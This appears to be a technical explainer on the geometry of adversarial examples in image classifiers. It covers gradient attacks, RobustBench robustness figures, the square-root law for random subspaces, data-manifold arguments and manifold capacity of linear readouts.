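ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If this formula were exact, the worst point of the L∞ ball would have a closed form. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker would add ε to pixel values where the gradient is positive and subtract ε where the gradient is negative. The loss would then grow by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In an L2 ball, the worst change would be a step of length ε along g, and the loss would grow by ε‖g‖.

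One gradient is thus enough to find the worst of the cube's 2^3072 corners. Suppose every entry of g has magnitude 0.01, with mixed signs. Moving each value by 0.031 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 0.96, which reduces the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.35. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the loss by only 0.017, because the contributions mostly cancel. The ratio between the two changes is √3072, or about 55.

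Real networks are not exactly linear, so the usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step. Each time, it computes the gradient, moves a little, and brings the result back into the ball if necessary. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that with some standard step sizes the search never reached the surface of the ball, so the attack effectively used a smaller radius than intended.

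A gradient is less useful on B(x). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the three parameters is Jᵀg. It describes the loss only while the columns of J keep roughly the same direction, which they may do for no more than a few pixels. The loss can rise and fall several times across the box of allowed parameters, so a search that climbs from the starting point may stop at a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues found more failures by trying every point of a grid than by taking gradient steps.

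### The best accuracy at radius 8/255

In April 2026 the highest worst-case accuracy listed on the public leaderboard RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255 was 73.71 per cent. The classifier is a large convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024). It labels 93.68 per cent of unchanged test images correctly, so the attack lowers its accuracy by about 20 points. The leaderboard's network with ordinary training gets 94.78 per cent on unchanged images and 0.0 per cent under attack. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 gets 44.04 per cent under attack.

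In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure of 74.97 per cent accuracy under attack, with 95.76 per cent on unchanged images. Their network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The 74.97 per cent appears to be the highest published accuracy under attack, but they measured it themselves and it was not on the leaderboard in April. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, reports gains in both kinds of accuracy from a different addition to training, so the highest figure may have risen slightly since.

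All of these numbers are upper bounds, because they come from a search that can miss failures. The standard search, a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, sometimes does. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first on the uncorrected figure. Another entry on the leaderboard fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when attackers reused adversarial examples made for a related network. The linear picture explains why AutoAttack can miss such failures, since a gradient-based attack works only as well as the gradients describe the loss.

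Much of the progress has come from more data and longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, with shorter training and a weaker attack than AutoAttack, accuracy under attack was 57 per cent with the original images alone and 74 per cent when nine tenths of the training data was synthetic. Accuracy under attack remains much lower for small networks trained with little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 paper, reports 50.45 per cent for an 18-layer network after fast, single-step adversarial training.

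Robust training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for this radius and found an average accuracy of 87.49 per cent on unchanged images and 53.44 per cent under attack. The accuracy on unchanged images was on average 7.6 points lower than with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. For more than half of the models, no ordinary-training figure existed for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one, but the exact matches alone give almost the same drop.

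The best models on this benchmark still fail on about one test image in four. Success on the rest is weak evidence about B(x), because for the single-edge picture the ball covers shifts of only up to a sixteenth of a pixel.

### The square-root law for random subspaces

The gradient attack on the ball adds up thousands of small contributions. An attacker who can change only three numbers is much weaker if those numbers move the image along three randomly chosen directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much weaker. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace S and compare the shortest vector in S that changes the label when added to x with the shortest such vector in all of pixel space.

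For a linear classifier with two classes, the calculation is short. Let the label depend on the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b. The shortest way to the boundary runs along w, and its length is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖

An attacker who has to stay within S can only use the part of w that lies in S. Call this projection P_S w. The shortest way to the boundary now has length

|f(x)| / ‖P_S w‖

so the restriction makes it longer by the factor ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖. To find the typical size of this factor, rotate pixel space until S is spanned by the first m coordinate axes. Relative to S, the direction of w is now that of a random unit vector. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/d on average, so the first m add up to m/d on average. The length of the projection is therefore about √(m/d) times ‖w‖, and the shortest fooling perturbation is about √(d/m) times longer than without the restriction.

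For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, this factor is 55 for one random direction and 32 for three. It is only 10 when the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions of pixel space. An attacker restricted to such a subspace can still succeed with a perturbation ten times longer, which may remain hard to see.

The factor of 32 is typical, but the value varies widely between individual subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues prove bounds that are tight for large m. When m is about 250 or more, the square of the factor is between about 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m. For m = 3 and one pair of classes, their bounds guarantee only that the factor is between 14 and 143 with at least 90% probability. The exact distribution is narrower, with a median of 36 and a 90% probability that the factor is between about 20 and 93.

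#### The flatness condition

For a nonlinear classifier, the law requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat around x. Fawzi and colleagues measure its bending with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, and they use the smaller of the two sides. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is the radius of curvature, and its inverse is the curvature κ. A flat boundary has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. If r is the distance from x to the boundary, the condition is

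κ r ≤ (0.2 / ζ) × (m / d)

where ζ is close to 1 for large m and grows as m shrinks.

The factor m/d comes from how much the boundary bends over the distance an attacker travels. Over a distance s, a boundary with curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2. An attacker in a random subspace has to travel s = √(d/m) × r, so the boundary bends by about κr²d/(2m) on the way. That bend has to be small compared with r, so κr has to be small compared with m/d.

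The condition becomes severe when the subspace has few dimensions. For m = 3, with the failure probability in the formula set to 5 per cent, ζ is about 20. The radius of curvature then has to be about 100,000 times the distance from x to the boundary. The condition does not have to hold for classes whose boundary is far from x. It also applies to each pair of classes separately, because boundaries have sharp corners where three regions meet, even for a linear classifier.

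#### Tests on neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the shortest fooling perturbation, and divided that perturbation's length by the law's prediction. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 down to subspaces with a hundredth of the image space's dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the smallest subspace has about 31 dimensions, and the ratio there was 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.19. These measurements support the law well, though 31 dimensions is still about ten times more than m = 3.

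The evidence for flatness is less direct. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries and found the boundaries nearly straight except where several classes meet. A slice can miss bending in other directions, and they acknowledge that the curvature in their slices is not the curvature in the theorem.

Godfrey and colleagues asked a related question with the radius fixed: how often does projected gradient descent succeed when it may only use a random subspace? They tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a new random subspace for each image. In the ImageNet experiments, which used 10,000 images, the success rate fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the dimensions. For L2 attacks, the curves for different subspace sizes nearly coincided once they plotted success against

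ε × √(m/d)

This is the square-root law in another form, because reducing m/d by a factor of 100 has the same effect as reducing ε by a factor of 10.

For L∞ attacks the curves coincided when plotted against ε × (m/d), without the square root. This scaling can be explained with a linear classifier. If the attacker may change only m randomly chosen pixel values, the loss grows by ε times the sum of m absolute gradient entries, which is on average m/d of the full sum. An attacker limited to three of 3,072 pixel values would therefore need 1,024 times the radius to raise the loss by the same amount. If the original radius is 8/255, the new one is 32 times the range from black to white, so an attack that barely succeeds with all pixel values has practically no chance with three random ones.

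Godfrey and colleagues think the close fit with a linear model supports the view that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in many dimensions. They note that their subspaces are random and that a carefully chosen subspace can do better. They also find that the simple relation partly fails for attacks limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

### Why natural variation is not harmless

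The fact that turns and shifts use only three of 3,072 dimensions does not show that a classifier is safe against them. The factor of 32 applies to directions chosen without regard to the classifier. For any subspace, the factor is 1/c, where c is the length of the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace. Three random directions typically give c ≈ 1/32, but if the three tangent vectors of B(x) give c = 0.2, the factor is 5.

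Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into conditions for the existence of short adversarial perturbations in any given subspace. They consider a classifier with two classes and a score f, and prove that a subspace contains such perturbations for many images if

- the projection of the unit gradient of f onto the subspace has length at least α for most images;
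- the gradient itself has length at least β for most images;
- the gradient changes slowly from one point to another, by at most L per unit of distance.

For any budget ε up to αβ/L, the attack changes the label of nearly every image whose margin is at most αε/2. The margin here is f(x) divided by the length of the gradient, which is the distance to the boundary if f is linear. A second version of the theorem replaces the third condition with a gradient that stays almost constant within some radius. If f is linear and its gradient is perpendicular to the subspace, no perturbation in the subspace can change the label, however long it is.

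For a random subspace, α is about √(m/d), which gives the square-root law again up to a factor of 2. With only three random directions, the guarantee is almost empty because the random spread in α is about as large as α. But α can be much larger if the gradients at different images share directions. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient directions at 1,000 images, took the direction in which they varied most, and added it to separate test images. This one direction fooled the networks on a rapidly growing share of the test images as the budget rose. The networks were small. Two had hidden layers left at their random starting values, and one was trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. The experiment therefore shows that such directions can exist, but not how common they are in modern classifiers.

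Directions that vary smoothly across the image are another example. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted an attack to these directions by keeping only low spatial frequencies. Keeping a fraction r of the frequencies along each axis leaves a fraction r² of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would need perturbations 1/r times longer than in the full space. They found that adversarial examples are much denser among low frequencies and that searching only there gives perturbations close to the shortest possible. The advantage disappeared when they kept too few frequencies.

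The tangent vectors of shifts and turns are also far from random. Their largest entries lie along edges in the picture, where many classifiers get much of their information. This makes a strong alignment with the gradient plausible but doesn't prove it. A network that has learned to ignore small shifts has a gradient nearly perpendicular to the shift directions, so it handles these shifts better than the factor of 32 suggests.

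Natural changes are also much longer than the perturbations in the law. The factor of 32 multiplies the distance to the nearest misclassified image, which can be very small. If that distance is 0.15, for example, a perturbation limited to three random directions would need a length of about 4.8 to reach the boundary. Shifting a single strong edge by one pixel moves the image by 4.9, and most photographs have many edges. So natural changes could be long enough to reach the boundary even if their directions were no better than random ones.

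Over such distances the law's assumptions no longer describe B(x) well. The law applies to a flat subspace through x, whereas B(x) bends through many more dimensions than it has parameters. An attacker on B(x) can therefore use many more than three directions, though only in combinations that lie on the set. For the law to hold, the classifier's boundary would also have to stay flat over a much longer distance than that from x to its nearest misclassified neighbour, and the tests on random subspaces do not establish this.

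## Moving along the set of natural images and moving off it

The reachable set B(x) starts from a single photograph. The data manifold is much larger because it contains all the photographs that could turn up in a dataset. It includes different ships at many angles and positions, different weather and other kinds of object. Researchers assume that it also has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, compared with three for the reachable set in the running example of turns and shifts.

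Moving along the data manifold can change the correct label, since a path of plausible images may lead from a 5 to a 6. In B(x), by assumption, every image has the same label as x. Images in B(x) can also lie off the data manifold. For example, they may have black corners, which few photographs have, and if all the digits in a dataset are upright, a digit rotated by 30 degrees is off the manifold.

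### Tangent and normal directions

Here k is the dimension of the data manifold. Where the manifold is smooth, k tangent directions at x lead along it, and the remaining d − k directions, called normal directions, are perpendicular to these and lead away from it. The number of normal directions is the codimension, which is 3,037 for CIFAR-10 with k = 35.

A norm ball allows perturbations equally in all these directions. The averaging argument behind the √(d/m) law shows that a random perturbation has about k/d of its squared length in the tangent space. Here k/d is 1.1 per cent, so the tangent part is about a tenth as long as the whole perturbation. Almost every point in the ball therefore differs from x mainly in normal directions.

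An attack follows a gradient, and its perturbations could in principle tend toward directions tangent to the set of natural images. Their angle to the set is informative only when compared with that of random perturbations, which are already nearly perpendicular to it.

### The codimension argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and require a classifier to be correct at every point within distance ε of it. These points form a tube around the k-dimensional manifold that has all d dimensions of the image space. Training images lie on the manifold, so a network can fit them perfectly without learning anything about most of the tube. The number of directions in which the network's behaviour is unconstrained grows with the codimension, d − k.

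The simplest test uses two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, as the two classes. The circles lie in a plane, and all other coordinates are zero for every data point. In a network's first layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. The weights on the extra coordinates therefore get no gradient from the data and keep their random starting values, unless the training rule shrinks all weights. An attacker can change those coordinates to exploit the effect of these weights on the network's output.

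Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on 1,000 random points per circle and attacked them with one gradient step or several. Robustness, averaged over 20 training runs, fell steadily as they added coordinates. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. This is because, by Pythagoras' theorem, a change in the extra coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it doesn't affect which point is closest.

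They also measured the angle between the attack's perturbation and the normal space, which was small in nearly all cases. The table compares their figures with the share that random directions would reach, which follows from geometry alone.

| Codimension | Attack within 10 degrees of the normal space | Random direction within 10 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
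| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack direction is close to the normal space clearly more often than a random direction would be. At codimension 100 the two hardly differ, and at 500 the attack direction is close to the normal space slightly less often than a random one. The measurements fit the codimension argument but add little support for it in the high-dimensional cases that matter for images.

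### How many balls it takes to fill the tube

Adversarial training protects a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can need far more images than another method would. Their example has two flat k-dimensional sheets, one per class, at distance 2 from each other. The best boundary runs halfway between them, at distance 1 from each. They compare two learners:

- a ball learner, which is sure to be right only within distance 1 of a training point;
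- a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Take a point at height ε above its sheet, and let the closest training point on that sheet lie a distance δ to the side. The distance between the two is √(ε² + δ²). The ball learner needs this to be at most 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs it to be at most 2 − ε, the distance to the other sheet. Solving for δ gives

ball learner: δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

nearest neighbour: δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

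The number of points needed to cover a sheet at spacing δ grows like δ^−k, so the ball learner needs more points by a factor of

(2 / √(1 + ε))^k ≥ 2^(k/2)

This is at least 2 for k = 2, at least 1,024 for k = 20, and at least about 185,000 for k = 35. The gap is exponential in the dimension of the manifold, and the codimension doesn't appear in it.

Codimension enters through a different theorem, about volume. If the balls have the same radius ε as the tube, and ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself, the fraction of the tube that n balls fill is at most roughly

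(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) × ε^k n / V

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested two square sheets with sides of 20 and 450 training points in total, enough for balls of radius 1 to cover both sheets completely. With 100 normal directions, those balls fill at most 3.5 per cent of the tube, and with 500 at most 0.7 per cent. In many dimensions nearly all of a tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, and there a ball of the same radius has narrowed almost to a point.

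This result depends on the tube and the balls having equal radii. If the tube has radius 0.9 and the balls have radius 1, the spacing formula gives δ = 0.44, and about 2,200 points on the two sheets are enough whatever the codimension. The theorem therefore doesn't show that codimension alone makes training on balls hopeless.

The comparison of sample sizes is of only limited use because it assumes that the ball learner may do anything outside its balls, whereas a real network applies some of what it has learned there. To test real networks, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used ordinary adversarial training on the two sheets and looked for adversarial examples at the points farthest from the training data. They still found some at radii below 1, and found them more easily as the codimension rose. Training on 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, especially at low codimension, but the networks never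 matched the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

That advantage is much less certain for real images. On MNIST, nearest neighbours kept 78 per cent accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.5, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to zero. But the adversarial examples came from an attack on the network. A uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier's worst-case accuracy at that radius can exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11 per cent. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for nearest neighbours fooled it, often by making a digit look like one from another class.

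### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If ordinary attacks leave the manifold, one can also look for misclassified images that stay on it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) builds such images in two ways.

For a dataset of their own, FONTS, they knew the manifold exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them with six parameters, into pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. For existing datasets of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they had to learn an approximation. They trained a separate pair of networks for each class, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers z and a decoder that turns such a list back into an image. The attack then searches for a small change ζ to the list:

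max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of ℓ(dec(enc(x) + ζ), y; w)

This is again the inner problem of robust training, with G(x, ζ) = dec(enc(x) + ζ) as the variation map. The separate decoders are meant to preserve the label, because a decoder trained only on 5s should not produce a 6. On handwritten characters, the search found changes such as a missing tail on an 8. Stutz and colleagues found these examples much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. On faces, most of the results looked unrealistic because the learned decoders were too poor.

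To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, they measured how far each one lies from it. On FONTS, they searched for the transformation parameters whose image came closest to the adversarial example. That image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. The result was the same on the handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by the flat space through 50 neighbouring images.

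So the examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the attack is biased towards directions off the manifold, because a random perturbation would do the same. With six tangent directions among 784, a random perturbation's distance from the tangent space would be about 99.6 per cent of its length. Even for a perturbation with a tangent component 30 per cent of its length, the figure would be 95 per cent. The measurement therefore can't rule out that a modest movement along the manifold contributes to the failure.

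#### Are on-manifold failures just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors. An on-manifold example is an image that the data distribution could have produced, so a large enough test set would contain ones like it. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and found that the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as the test error fell. The relationship was close on FONTS and the handwritten characters and looser on clothing, where the learned decoders were less accurate. The success of ordinary attacks hardly depended on test error, except in adversarially trained networks.

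The argument is convincing about what kind of failures these are, but we can infer less from it about how many there are, because test error is an average and the attack looks for the worst case. Lowering the average error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent may leave worst-case accuracy at zero. If the attack can also reach images of a kind the data doesn't contain, such as rotated digits when every digit in the data is upright, the model can fail on them without any effect on test error.

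Training on on-manifold examples reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit shrank as the decoders got worse, and nearly vanished for clothing images. Using worst-case six-parameter transformations instead of the decoder restored the benefit, and worked better than using random transformations. Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy, and needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images to match normal training. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the network has to learn noise patterns in addition to its actual task.

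### A version of ImageNet that lies on a known manifold

Such experiments are hard to interpret when the generator is imperfect, because its images may lie off the true manifold. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the dataset. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on the training photographs. Then they replaced every photograph with the most similar image the generator could produce, judged by a mixture of perceptual similarity and pixel difference. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, therefore comes from a known input to the same generator.

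On this dataset, adversarial training on the generator's inputs improved accuracy on unchanged images and robustness to on-manifold attacks, but the network remained vulnerable to norm-ball attacks. Standard adversarial training, in pixel space, did not protect against on-manifold attacks. Training on both kinds of example gave about the same robustness to L∞ attacks as the standard method, and better accuracy on unchanged images. It also raised accuracy by 10 per cent against L2 perturbations and fog, neither of which was used in training.

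"Exact" here means exact for the generator's output, not for the set of natural photographs. Lin and colleagues note that this output may not be a manifold in the mathematical sense. But they saw similar improvements on the original photographs, so the result doesn't seem to depend on replacing them with the generator's output.

### When low-dimensional data ends the conflict with accuracy

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Javanmard and Mehrabi analyze a case in which the best classifier avoids this tradeoff. A hidden list z of k numbers follows a normal distribution centered at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. The image is x = φ(Wz), where W is a d × k matrix and φ is an increasing function that acts on each pixel value separately. An attacker may add any perturbation whose L_p norm is at most ε, with p at least 2.

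Let σ be the smallest non-zero singular value of W, that is, the least factor by which W stretches any z. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the most accurate classifier on unchanged images also becomes the best one under attack, in the limit of large d, if

ε d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ → 0

The reason is simplest when φ is the identity. The most accurate classifier recovers z from x, which discards the normal part of any perturbation and divides the tangent part by at least σ. A perturbation in the L_p ball has Euclidean length at most ε d^(1/2 − 1/p), so it moves the recovered z by at most the expression above. If that bound goes to zero, the attack can change only labels that were almost undecided.

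The condition requires a change in z to spread widely across pixel space compared with the attack, and it doesn't contain k. If the entries of W are independent standard normals and k is much smaller than d, σ is about √d. An L2 attack of fixed radius then becomes harmless as d grows. For an L∞ attack, the two factors of √d cancel, so low dimension alone isn't enough to meet the condition at a fixed radius.

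The theorem also allows bad classifiers. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct one whose error under attack stays above its ordinary error by a fixed amount, however large d is. But they also prove that, in their models, a form of adversarial training finds good classifiers without being given W. On CIFAR-10, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 still lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so either training doesn't find such a classifier or photographs don't fit their models.

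### The dimension of what a network calls a cat

Another approach is to study the images that a classifier labels as cats, rather than photographs of cats. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the perceptual manifold of a class as all images to which a network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class probability, keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the manifold's dimension from the samples by two methods.

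The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and d if the variation is the same in every direction. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In an n-dimensional set, the fraction of these ratios above μ is μ^−n, so half of them exceed 1.035 when n = 20 and 1.0014 when n = 500. In high dimensions, this method underestimates n unless it has an enormous number of samples.

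| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The surrounding space has 3,072 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, with a participation ratio of about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" at this image size. At CLIP's full input size of 150,528 values, the ratio was above 135,000, and a string of random letters gave about the same ratio as a real description.

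Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network classifies as cats with high confidence but a person doesn't. They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist, since the region the network classifies as cats fills so much of pixel space that it passes close to every image.

#### Distance to an ellipsoid

They support the idea with a simple model. Let the confident region be an ellipsoid with n dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube of all images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

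(d − n)/6 + max(0, √(n/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the difference between two random pixel values, which has variance 1/6. Each of the d − n directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contributes that amount. Within its own n dimensions, the image lies about √(n/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

For small n the squared distance is about 500, close to the 512 between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii spread evenly between 6 and 30. The formula gives 11 for these radii because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball. Finding the nearest point of the ellipsoid directly gives about 52.

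The model shows why distance should fall as dimension rises, but the distance it gives is still too large to match adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends only 1.74 from its centre. Support for the explanation therefore depends on measurements of real networks.

#### The comparison of 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, with worst-case accuracies from zero to above 70 per cent. More robust networks had lower-dimensional confident regions, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. The squared distance the search travelled from the noise ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. Searches that started from photographs travelled slightly shorter distances but followed the same pattern. Both trends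 also appeared on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8.

Most samples look like noise to a person. In one of the most robust networks, samples of a horse, a dog and a deer were recognisable, and their regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43 per cent worst-case accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable.

#### What the estimates measure

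A network's class probability is a continuous function of the pixels, so if it is above 0.9 at some image, it stays above 0.9 under any sufficiently small change to that image. The set of images where the probability is above 0.9 is therefore open, and unless it is empty it has the full 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. This is true of ordinary networks and of the most robust ones. It is also true of people, provided that someone who is sure a picture shows a cat stays sure after a very faint change to its pixels.

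The figures of 3,060 and 250 must therefore describe how the samples spread out. A cloud with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 3,062 has full dimension but a participation ratio of only 10.6. The ratio can also exceed the true dimension, because a one-parameter curve can have a high ratio if it bends through many dimensions.

How the samples spread depends on where the search begins. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million samples of it would give an estimated ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's figure is almost the same, presumably because the search barely has to move before the network is confident. In a robust network the search travels further, so the gradient has more influence on the result. The fall in dimension and the growth in distance may therefore be largely the same effect. Both also come close to measuring robustness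 at noise images, which makes the correlation less surprising.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The natural samples are photographs, while the network's samples are the first images past the threshold on a path from noise. Nobody has sampled the human region by following such paths.

Almost any noise image is close to another image that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat, and the more robust networks have far fewer of these cat images. But a correlation among existing networks doesn't establish that lowering the participation ratio would make a network robust, nor does this evidence show that robustness requires matching human dimension.

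### Failures that exist and failures that an attack can reach

All of these measurements depend on a search, which may miss a failure that is there. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, built a theory around this distinction. It starts from a smooth, compact data manifold with a probability distribution on it, a classifier's decision boundary, a measure p of the size of a change, and a set of permitted paths through pixel space. The escape energy of an image x is

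φ(x) = the smallest p(x, z), where z is the point at which a permitted path from x first meets the boundary

Strictly, φ(x) is an infimum, since there may be no path that attains it. The images with φ(x) ≤ δ form the escape set at budget δ, and its probability is the share of the data that is vulnerable. If p is Euclidean distance and all paths are allowed, φ(x) is the distance to the decision boundary. If the paths have to stay in B(x), φ(x) is the smallest pixel distance at which a turned or shifted version of x reaches the boundary.

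None of this refers to an attack. Huang separately considers whether a particular procedure reaches the boundary using what it can observe along its path, and compares this distinction to the one in computer science between a problem having a solution and an algorithm finding one. MeanSparse is a practical example, because its measured accuracy fell when the attack used better gradients, although the network and its escape set had not changed.

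The theory defines these two questions precisely and separately, but Huang describes its scope as "structural rather than algorithmic". It is a framework for describing failures and does not supply a new attack, training method or proof of robustness for a given network.

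## How radius and dimension together limit a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one can calculate whether failures must exist without searching for them. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, the flat set of points x with wᵀx = 0. The classifier is right about every point in a reachable set if the whole set lies on the correct side. Most image networks end in a linear classifier that acts on features, the numbers the previous layer outputs. The earlier layers map each reachable set in pixel space to a set of points in feature space. Neuroscientists study the same problem in the brain and call such a set an object manifold.

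Manifold capacity measures how many of these sets a hyperplane can separate. Suppose there are P sets in a space of N features, each labeled +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. As P grows relative to N, the probability that some hyperplane separates the +1 sets from the −1 sets drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The capacity α is the ratio P/N where this drop happens.

### From points to unbounded sets

If every set is a single point, α = 2. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from a result by Thomas Cover, who in 1965 counted the labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. Unless the points are specially arranged, the number is

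2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ]

out of 2^P, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this is 8 of the 16 labellings. When P = 2N it is always exactly half, and the change around that value gets sharper as N grows. With 1,000 features, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate 1,800 randomly labelled points but almost certainly not 2,200.

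At the other extreme, each set extends without limit in D directions of its own. The vector w must be perpendicular to all PD directions, because otherwise the sets would cross the hyperplane. This leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate P points, and setting P = 2(N − PD) gives α = 1/(D + ½), or 0.29 for D = 3. Any bounded set with D dimensions has a capacity between 1/(D + ½) and 2.

### The product R√D

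Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, calculated the capacity for balls. The centres lie in random directions from the origin, each ball extends in D random directions, and R is the ball's radius divided by its centre's distance from the origin.

Let w have length 1. A ball extends towards the hyperplane by its radius times the length of w's projection onto the ball's D directions. By the averaging argument behind the square-root law, this projection has length about √(D/N), so a ball whose centre is at distance 1 from the origin extends by R√(D/N). The distance of such a centre from a random hyperplane is typically about 1/√N. Measured in that unit, the ball extends by

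κ = R√D

and N drops out. For large D, separating the balls is therefore as hard as separating their centres with a margin of κ, meaning that every centre must be at least κ units from the hyperplane on the correct side.

Elizabeth Gardner had solved the problem for points with a margin in the late 1980s. Her result is

1/α = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Here t is the margin that a centre gets from the other sets' influence on w. If t is less than κ, the set has to pull w towards itself to make up the shortfall, κ − t. The squared pulls of all P sets add up to N, so the average squared shortfall is N/P, or 1/α. Expanding the square and integrating gives

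α = 1 / [ (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ) ]

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The capacity is 2 at κ = 0, about 0.52 at κ = 1 and about 0.20 at κ = 2. For larger κ it is almost exactly 1/(1 + κ²).

The table applies the formula to two kinds of set. The first is wide but extends in only ten directions, as a set of natural variations might. The second is a small ball that extends in all 3,072 dimensions of its space. The radii are illustrative, not measured.

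| | Wide set | Small ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radius R | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Dimension D | 10 | 3,072 |
| R√D | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Capacity | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Sets separable with 3,072 features | about 1,700 | about 520 |

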